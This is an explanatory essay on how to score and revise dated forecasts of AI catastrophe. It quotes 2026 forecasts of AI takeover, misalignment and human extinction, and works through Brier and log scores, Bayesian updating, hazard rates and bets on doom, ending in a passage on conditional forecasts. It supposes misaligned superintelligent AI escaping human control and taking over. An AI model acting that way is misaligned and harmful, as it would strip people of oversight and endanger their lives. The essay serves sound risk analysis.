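# Scoring and revising near-term forecasts of AI catastrophe in light of failed predictions of doom

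## What dated forecasts of AI catastrophe say

A dated forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a given date. In the autumn of 2026, several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers made dated forecasts that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control. Their dates range from a few months to ten years away. Earlier generations heard similar warnings about poison gas and nuclear war, and civilization survived. Those failed warnings do not settle whether the new forecasts are sound, though they make them easy to dismiss. The practical problem is how to score such a forecast fairly, and how far the forecaster should change course when the date passes without a catastrophe.

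Most of the forecasts assume the same route to catastrophe. AI companies already use their own systems for part of their research. If those systems become good enough to build better successors, which then build better ones themselves, progress could speed up sharply. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. It could lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Forecasters fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and that nobody could then stop it.

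### The wording of the autumn 2026 forecasts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. The post had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ..." (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon was reporting his colleagues' beliefs, and he gave no probability. Marcus (2026), who thinks the scenario is not worth worrying about, reports in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. That would be 2031, slightly past the end of the decade. Coxon also told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he left before any of his equity vested,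 which is relevant to his sincerity but not to his accuracy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, and he put his own estimate of the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". He called the risk from present models low and was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

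A second cluster followed in November, after METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) notes that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, was responding to an analysis of that estimate. He saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally", either because "you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his full sentence and one from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future "within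 3-12 months".

Paul Christiano has given the most figures, and they need the most careful reading. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Dellinger reports that he then estimated a 4% chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI in the following year, rising to 15% over three years, and called both figures subjective. In a Toronto lecture on November 10, he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", as Gibbs (2026) words it in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. He gave no time frame for that. In the same lecture he spoke of a meaningful risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, and of "something like a coin flip" within three years if companies build as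 fast as they can, which he does not expect. Six days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

| Forecaster | Event | Period ends | Chance | Stated condition |
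|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "could" | None |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | More than 10% | None |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of human control | September 2027 / September 2029 | 4% / 15% | None |
| Lifland, November | Humanity no longer controls its future | February to November 2027 | "might" | None |
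| Shlegeris, November | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | November 2027 | Maybe 20% | None |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% | None |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | November 2029 | About 50% | Companies build as fast as they can |

The usual ways of scoring a probability forecast require a single number, a defined event, and a date by which a judge can tell whether the event happened. Few of the forecasts in the table include all three. Coxon's statement has no number, so a peaceful 2031 could not show it to be false. It can be checked as a report of what his former colleagues believe, and Hubinger's reply is some evidence that the report is accurate. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is equally consistent with 11% and 60%. Scoring him at 10% gives him the best score his statement allows if the event doesn't happen and the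 worst if it does. Shlegeris gave a usable number, but his event is loosely defined. If a major war begins in 2027 and AI played some part in its origins, a judge would have to decide whether misalignment caused it and whose normal life must stop for the forecast to count as correct.

Christiano's 50% forecast has a different weakness. It is conditional, meaning that it applies only if a stated condition holds, and he said the condition probably will not hold. If the companies slow down and no takeover follows, that outcome will not test the 50%. His unconditional forecasts of 4% and 10% are much easier to score. They also show how quickly he revised his one-year figure, which more than doubled in about two months.

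These details get lost in retelling. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, attributed Shlegeris's 20% forecast to Christiano and shortened the three years in Christiano's own 50% forecast to "the next year or so". A reader who judged Christiano by that article in late 2027 would hold him to another man's forecast, and to a 50% forecast that he had made for a later date and with a condition. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, grouped forecasts by Coxon and Hubinger with old promises about the end of spam and life in the metaverse, though neither man's date had arrived when the article appeared.

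### Time until what?

People in the field speak of their "timelines", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that such a timeline can run to:

- an AI system with particular capabilities;
- some impact in the physical world;
- a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome;
- the takeover of AI research by AI, with people out of the loop;
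- a visible takeover, with AI systems clearly in charge;
- the death of every person.

Coxon and Hubinger forecast extinction. Lifland's worry and Christiano's September warning of "irreversible loss of control" are closest to the point of no return. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), Christiano also said in September that he expected building superintelligence without stronger alignment to mean losing control of it permanently, and that most people might then die. His 10% is the probability of takeover, not extinction, though takeover might lead to mass death. Comparing it directly with Hubinger's figure would wrongly suggest that Christiano sees the same danger arriving ten times sooner.

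A forecast that humanity will pass a point of no return is harder to score than a forecast of extinction, which is wrong if anyone is alive on its due date. Mowshowitz expects humanity to gradually lose the ability to change course, and he calls passing the point of no return during 2027 realistic, "although unlikely". If that happened in October 2027, people might still be going to work and reading the news in December, and a judge would record a year without catastrophe.

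Mowshowitz's first item is a capability forecast, which gives a date by which AI systems will be able to do something, such as reach a score on a test or automate a job. A catastrophe forecast gives a date for mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a capability forecast in the AI Futures Project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean, roughly, that a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. In a debate recorded by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil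 put it at about 20%. These are also capability forecasts, and a person could accept either one and still expect no catastrophe.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easy to confuse with forecasts of catastrophe when the capabilities are alarming. Patel titled the Christiano interview "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title describes what AI could do, and an AI able to overthrow a government may never try. In the interview Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and he gave a separate 10% for takeover. Dividing the 10% by the one third does not show how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be, because the one third assumes no slowdown and the 10% allows for one. With no slowdown he put takeover at "significantly more than" 10%, so if takeover requires superintelligence, he must think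 the chance of takeover is above 30% once superintelligence exists.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked often and piece by piece, so forecasters can already learn from them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own group's predictions for 2025 the following February. A good record on capabilities lends some support to a catastrophe forecast, since the feared route to catastrophe depends on new capabilities. But it does not test whether an AI that could cause a catastrophe would do so.

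### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a carefully chosen date can mislead. The title suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected human-level AI in 2027. In a note added in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", they explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

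The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years and the possibility that it never happens. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. She also gives an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027, so if it doesn't, the headline "forecaster wrong about 2027" would describe an outcome she expected.

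This pattern is common in technology forecasts, because an event can come only a little earlier than expected but a great deal later. It also means that two forecasts naming the same year can differ greatly in strength. In 2025, the AI Futures Project gave 2027 as a mode. In its November 2026 update, the group wrote that its Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, which puts more than half of the probability in that one year. If 2027 ends without such a system and without a deliberate slowdown, that will count much more against the later forecast than the earlier one.

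### Flat predictions, probabilities and "90 percent right"

In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. His certainty damaged his credibility as the years passed. Mueller (2026) recalls this prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* and argues that today's forecasters are more cagey. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right".

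Some critics would prefer that the forecasters give no numbers. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, so Hubinger's 10% seems more authoritative than it should. This is a fair warning against reading the figure like an insurer's table, and Christiano concedes much of it by calling his own figures subjective. But without numbers the forecasters would fall back on "could" and "might", and Mueller's complaint applies more strongly to those words than to 10%, because a forecast that something "could" happen can never be shown wrong.

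Calling a forecaster "90 percent right" confuses how confident they were with how much credit they deserve. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance and then sees a quiet period, a part of the forecast's time span in which the catastrophe does not happen, was correct that quiet was likely. People who gave extinction a 1% or one-in-a-million chance were also correct, and they deserve a better score because they expected quiet more confidently.

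Mueller's claim that a quiet decade reveals little is better supported. If the true ten-year risk is 10%, about ninety out of a hundred worlds like this one would survive the decade. If it is 1%, about ninety-nine would. Someone who reaches 2036 safely will therefore have learned only a little about which estimate was better. Daily results soon expose a weather forecaster who says 10% too often, but extinction offers a single trial, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. Quiet periods are stronger evidence against higher estimates. If Christiano's 50% estimate had been unconditional, three quiet years would count noticeably against it, and a single quiet period is enough to refute a prediction that catastrophe will definitely happen within it.

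It also matters when in the forecast period the risk falls. Hubinger's risk is spread unevenly over his ten years, because he thinks present models pose little danger and fears something that does not exist yet. If 2027 passes without catastrophe and superintelligence has not arrived, that is almost no evidence against his forecast, because he expected such a year to be safe. Several years without catastrophe after superintelligence arrives would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

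## How much a quiet year counts against a forecast

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before anyone forecast an AI takeover. Someone who gives rain a 20% chance is neither right nor wrong when the day stays dry, yet some forecasters clearly do better than others. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to mark them. The scorer writes down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, takes the gap between that outcome and the stated probability, and squares it:

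Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. When there are many forecasts the scorer averages them, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) this average is the most common way of judging a forecaster. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score and changes no ranking.)

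The main alternative is the log score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952:

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

If a period passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave catastrophe a probability p scores −ln(1 − p), because 1 − p is the probability they gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better.

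| Stated chance of catastrophe | Brier score if quiet | Brier score if catastrophe | Log score if quiet | Log score if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

A quiet period slightly worsens the scores of forecasters who gave catastrophe a 10% or 20% chance. Under the log score, a forecaster who was certain of catastrophe gets an infinite penalty, which no success on other questions can offset. A flat prediction like Hans Morgenthau's of a third world war gets the same penalty once it has a date and that date passes without the war.

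Headlines like "forecaster wrong about 2027" rest on a much cruder rule, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score. It gives full marks if the outcome the forecaster thought most likely happens and nothing otherwise, so the 0.1%, 10% and 20% forecasters all get full marks for a quiet year. Mueller's "90 percent right" complaint stems from this result, which the Brier and log scores both avoid.

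### Why stating an honest number gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement would do as well. The Brier score passes with a line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

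If a forecaster believes the probability of a catastrophe is q and announces p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 if she announces 10%, and 0.10 if she announces either 20% or zero.

The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the score is lowest at p = q. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove both results in much the same way for earthquake forecasting, where the event in question also almost never happens.

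Improper rules can look reasonable. Suppose a judge penalized forecasters by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and announces a probability p would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is smallest when p is zero, so she would do best to announce that there is no risk. Serafini and colleagues found a subtler failure in a score that seismologists had used in forecasting experiments. It treats the forecasters as gamblers who split a pot according to how much each staked on what happened. The score is proper only when there are two gamblers. With three or more, if the event is rare and most of the others have set their probabilities too high, a forecaster gains by going far below the true probability. A retrospective that gave the most credit to the forecaster whose forecast was furthest below those of an alarmed crowd would repeat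 the mistake.

The two proper scores also treat small probabilities differently. Serafini and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of one in a thousand, about what seismologists had estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast higher than 0.2%. The log score gives a forecast of zero the worst possible average score, because the event can happen. They suggest that the log score may suit cases where overconfidence puts lives at risk, which would include extinction. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the log score is also the better choice when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

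### What one quiet year does to belief

A score grades the forecaster, while most readers want to know whom to believe. For that they need the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under a rival. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance this year and a sceptic gives it 0.1%, they give a quiet year probabilities of 0.80 and 0.999, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.80. A reader who began the year thinking the two equally likely to be right should, after a quiet year, put the odds at 0.8 to 1, which gives the forecaster about a 44% chance of being right.

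The log score gives the same information as the likelihood ratio. The forecaster's score for the quiet year is 0.223 and the sceptic's is 0.001. The difference, 0.222, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding log scores over several years is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

If the forecaster repeats the 20% forecast every January and every year is quiet, the same reader's confidence in the forecaster falls to 25% after five years and 10% after ten. A reader who started out 90% confident would need about ten quiet years to fall to 50%. Each quiet year lowers confidence only a little because the forecaster already gave a quiet year an 80% chance. One catastrophe would change confidence far more, since the forecaster gave a catastrophe 200 times the probability that the sceptic did. These calculations treat survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers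 dispute.

One can also test a forecast without comparing it with a rival, by calculating how likely the run of quiet years would be if the forecast were right. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 20%, the chance of thirteen quiet years in a row is 0.8 to the power of 13, or 5.5%. A fourteenth lowers it to 4.4%, below the 5% that statisticians conventionally use as a cut-off. A forecast of 10% per decade takes much longer to fail. The chance of 28 quiet decades in a row is 5.2%, and a 29th lowers it to 4.7%. If no catastrophe occurred, Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% and repeated every decade from 2026, would not fail this test until 2316.

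Under the 20% forecast, fourteen quiet years in a row have a 4.4% chance, but the probability that the forecaster is right also depends on the reader's starting confidence. A reader who began 90% sure that the forecaster was right, rather than the sceptic, would still be about 29% sure after those years.

### When in the period the danger falls

So far this section has assumed that every year carries the same risk. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet, can change over time, and most disputes about quiet years are about this rate.

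Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out one case with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After i empty drawers out of n, a starting chance L becomes

L(n − i) / (n − iL)

After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67%, and after seven it falls to 33%. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% and then 33%. The searcher is right to become more doubtful about the desk and more hopeful about the next drawer.

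The same formula works with years in place of drawers. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, then after five quiet years the chance of catastrophe in the remaining five is 0.1 × 5 / (10 − 0.5), or about 5.3%. The hazard rises slightly, from 1% in the first year to 1.05% in the sixth.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the letter problem and a similar one about waiting for a late bus, and none of them got every number right. The most common error was to keep the probability that the letter was in the desk at 80%, however many drawers turned out empty. A forecaster who says "10% by 2036" in 2026 and again in 2031 makes the same error, unless something else has raised the risk or the original forecast placed the risk late in the period. Almost as many students subtracted ten points for each empty drawer, which gives 40% after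 four drawers when the correct answer is 67%. Critics of very confident forecasts can make this error too. It hardly matters for a 10% forecast, because halfway through the period subtraction gives 5% and the correct answer is 5.3%.

A risk spread evenly over a fixed window runs out when the window closes, but a constant annual risk does not. If the risk is 1.05% every year, it adds up to 10% over ten years, and after ten quiet years the next ten still carry 10%. A forecaster who knew the rate could honestly restate the figure each decade, but nobody knows the rate for AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster reaches her 10% by thinking it equally likely that the risk is 20% per decade and that there is none. A quiet decade should lower her probability that the risk is 20% from 50% to about 44%, and so lower her forecast for the next decade to 8.9%.

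| Belief behind "10% in ten years" | Chance for years 6–10, after five quiet years | Chance for years 11–20, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the ten years, none later | 5.3% | 0% |
| Constant hazard, rate known | 5.1% | 10% |
| Constant 20% per decade or no risk, equally likely | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| All in years 6–10, none later | 10% | 0% |

Forecasts with the same headline figure can thus imply very different later forecasts. In the top three rows, a quiet first half roughly halves the chance of catastrophe in the original window, and the rows differ only after the window has closed.

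The bottom row is a simple version of Hubinger's view, in which the danger begins only once AI systems gain a capability they do not yet have. Until then, the forecaster and the sceptic both expect quiet years, so the likelihood ratio for a quiet year is 1.

How much a quiet year counts against a forecast of this kind depends on whether the system it warned about appeared. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a certain system appears early in the year, and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe by December if it does. Her chance of catastrophe for the year is 20%. A sceptic agrees about the 40% but thinks the system nearly harmless. If the system never appears, the year gives no evidence about its danger, because both gave that outcome 60%. If it appears and nothing happens, she gave that outcome 20% and the sceptic gave it almost 40%. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.5, so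 a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give her a one in three chance. Someone who knows only that the year was quiet has to average the two cases, and gets a ratio of 0.80 again.

She can still be scored on the 40% she gave for the system's arrival, which earns a Brier score of 0.16 if it fails to appear. She also needs to say in advance how anyone would recognise the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, expects everyone to die soon after the creation of smarter-than-human AI unless there are breakthroughs in safety. That forecast depends on a capability, not a date, so no quiet year can count against it until people agree that the capability exists. A question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, is an attempt to make this measurable, using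 the share of world output that goes to human labour.

A forecaster who publishes a probability distribution over dates can be scored as the years go by. For each quiet year, the scorer squares the probability she gave to the event having happened by the end of that year, then adds up the results as a penalty. Since a sum of proper scores is itself proper, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true probabilities. After five quiet years, someone who spread 10% evenly over the decade has a penalty of 0.0055, someone who put it all in the last five years has zero, and someone who put it all in the first year has 0.05. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) discusses the continuous version of this sum, among other rules, for events that may not have happened by the time the scorer stops watching. It would be improper to wait for the event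 and then reward forecasters in proportion to the probability they had put on the actual date, because they could raise their expected reward by putting extra probability on their single most likely year.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

Experts usually defend their failed predictions. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied professional observers of world politics and described a defence he called "I was almost right", in which the expert keeps a theory because the predicted event nearly happened. The investment-research site CXO Advisory's summary of his later book on political judgment lists others, including bad luck and being "off on timing".

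A forecaster who claims to have been wrong only about timing is sometimes right. We can check this with the arithmetic above, by updating the forecast as first stated on what has happened since and comparing the result with the new forecast. If they match, the new date is a legitimate revision, even if it is much later, but a forecaster who has only moved the date is evading the failed prediction.

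Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AI takeover that year because she expects AI to be doing all AI research by summer. A year later there has been no takeover, and she gives 20% for 2028. If AI is still not doing all AI research, her capability forecast was wrong and should be scored as a miss. But a year without the capability is no evidence about how dangerous it would be, so she can reasonably repeat the 20% if she explains why 2028 now looks as likely for the capability as 2027 did a year ago. If AI did take over the research in June and six quiet months followed, repeating the 20% is much harder to justify. She expected the danger to come from this capability, so she should now think it less dangerous, by an amount that depends on how soon she had expected trouble to start.

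She may have said in advance that the risk is a steady 20% a year. Repeating the figure is then consistent, but each repetition is a new forecast and gets its own score. After fourteen quiet years, her log scores add up to 3.1 and the sceptic's to 0.014. A scorer who counts every restated forecast does not need to guess whether the forecaster is sincere. But only forecasts for separate periods should be counted separately. "10% in the next ten years", repeated every January for ten years, does not amount to ten separate forecasts, because each window shares nine years with the one before.

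Forecasts that become more alarming should pass the same test. Christiano's figure for the coming year more than doubled between September and November 2026. Two quiet months cannot have raised it, so the increase must come either from other evidence or from the forecast now covering a period two months later, when he expects the danger to be greater.

It is hard to say how much a quiet year should change a forecast that gave one probability for one period and nothing for later periods. Nobody can derive the new figure from the old one, so the argument turns to motives. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools negotiate "reputational bets" beforehand, agreeing how far each should shift its beliefs after a given outcome, and keep scorecards to encourage both sides to honour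 them. For AI forecasts, such an agreement would mostly need a named capability and the probability of catastrophe in each year, given none before it.

### One forecast, and many people making it

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. A single event either happens or doesn't, so its frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Even if a forecaster correctly gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them will happen.

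When events are rarer, it takes far more observations to tell two forecasts apart. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake models, one giving each patch of the map a 0.1% chance of a quake and the other a third of that. With 10,000 patches, the data clearly favour the higher forecast only if more than twelve quakes occur, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is right, about ten quakes should occur, so even 10,000 observations would clearly favour it only about one time in five.

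In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't stand in for the missing record on AI catastrophe. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe them. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the better one ahead on the log score, and a trillion on the Brier score. A person who habitually exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have a good record.

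The figures depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough for the log score. That is still far too many to collect for extinction. But the argument concerns the difference between 1% and almost nothing, and several of the autumn forecasts are much higher than 1%. If a forecast gave 20% a year, as Shlegeris's did for his first year, quiet years would become meaningful evidence against it within about a decade.

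Narayanan and Kapoor also say that because the log score penalizes very low forecasts so heavily, a forecaster who is unsure should choose the high end of her range. This overstates the incentive, because under a proper score her best answer is the average of her range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should say about 5%, which is half her high figure but fifty times her low one. When the range is this wide, the high end still largely determines the average.

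More forecasters do not help much if they are all repeating one argument. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group whose errors go together is worth a smaller number of independent people. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J experts whose opinions all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

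equivalent independent experts = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. With that correlation, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters, and a hundred such people would be equivalent to 1.7. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 among experts in medicine, economics and sport.

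The formula is for repeated numerical estimates, and no one has measured the correlation among people who forecast AI catastrophe, though it is probably high. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, and most of the autumn forecasts rely on the same argument about recursive self-improvement. If that argument is wrong, all the forecasts that rely on it lose their support. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is sound, though it doesn't count against it.

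Critics should count a quiet year only once, however many people forecast catastrophe for it. If five people each give a 20% chance of catastrophe in the same year and the year is quiet, that is one observation, and the likelihood ratio against their shared view is 0.80. Multiplying the ratios for all five failed forecasts gives 0.33, which counts the same quiet year five times.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

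Economists often say that betting reveals what people really believe, but someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect if he is right. Caplan (2017), an economist who considers the fear of AI doom fanciful, got around this in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him $100 up front, in January 2017. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

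Paying $200 to receive $100 looks like a statement that doom by 2030 is at least as likely as not. That would be right if money today were worth the same as money in 2030. It isn't, and thirteen years is a long loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation, the bet pays for him only when he puts the chance of doom above

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
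|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

For Caplan the same figures are upper limits, and the bet is worth taking if his own estimate of doom is lower. At a real interest rate of 2%, his willingness to bet shows only that he puts the chance of doom below 35%. At 5.5%, someone sure the world would survive could take Yudkowsky's side and lose nothing. Caplan himself wrote that he saw it mainly as a bet on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, and another commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle up.

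Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go match between the AI program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won every bet he made. So Yudkowsky proposed, half as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive.

A newer bet is better evidence of what the pessimist believes. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. The money doubles in under four years, a real interest rate of at least 19%. If Colbourn could borrow elsewhere at a real rate of 5%, he should accept only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above roughly 39%. But $250 is a small sum, and he might be willing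 to lose it to publicize his cause.

Caplan adds that pessimists who meant what they said would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That might be true of someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, but it isn't true of most of the autumn forecasters. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so for someone who believes it, the interest rate on a loan is in effect about one percentage point lower than it is for everyone else, which is too small a difference to make most people borrow heavily.

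A bet's odds are much easier to interpret when either side could collect its winnings. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet on whether US real output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so MacAskill's side should want it only if they think the chance is higher, and Moll's side only if they think it is lower. The 20% is still a slightly inaccurate guide to their beliefs, because winnings matter less to people whose country has just become 15% richer.

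## Forecasts that hold only under a condition

In 1936 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain statements of the form "if A, then B". According to *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021), he counted such a statement as true if A and B both happen, and false if A happens without B. If A does not happen, the statement is void, just as a bet on a horse is usually refunded if the horse doesn't run.

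Forecasting sites such as Metaculus also score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how Metaculus users forecast whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. They gave a 56% chance if the rival search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and 44% if it did not.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is conditional, because Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially, the forecast is void, whether or not the system is built.

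### What each outcome proves

Suppose an invented forecaster gives the system a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall chance that the system arrives is then

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45

The year can end in four ways, and in each case a scorer can compute Brier scores for three of her probabilities. Lower scores are better.

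| What happens in 2027 | Chance she gave it | Her 30% for a slowdown | Her 60% or 10% for the system | Her overall 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, system arrives | 42% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| No slowdown, no system | 28% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Slowdown, system arrives anyway | 3% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Slowdown, no system | 27% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

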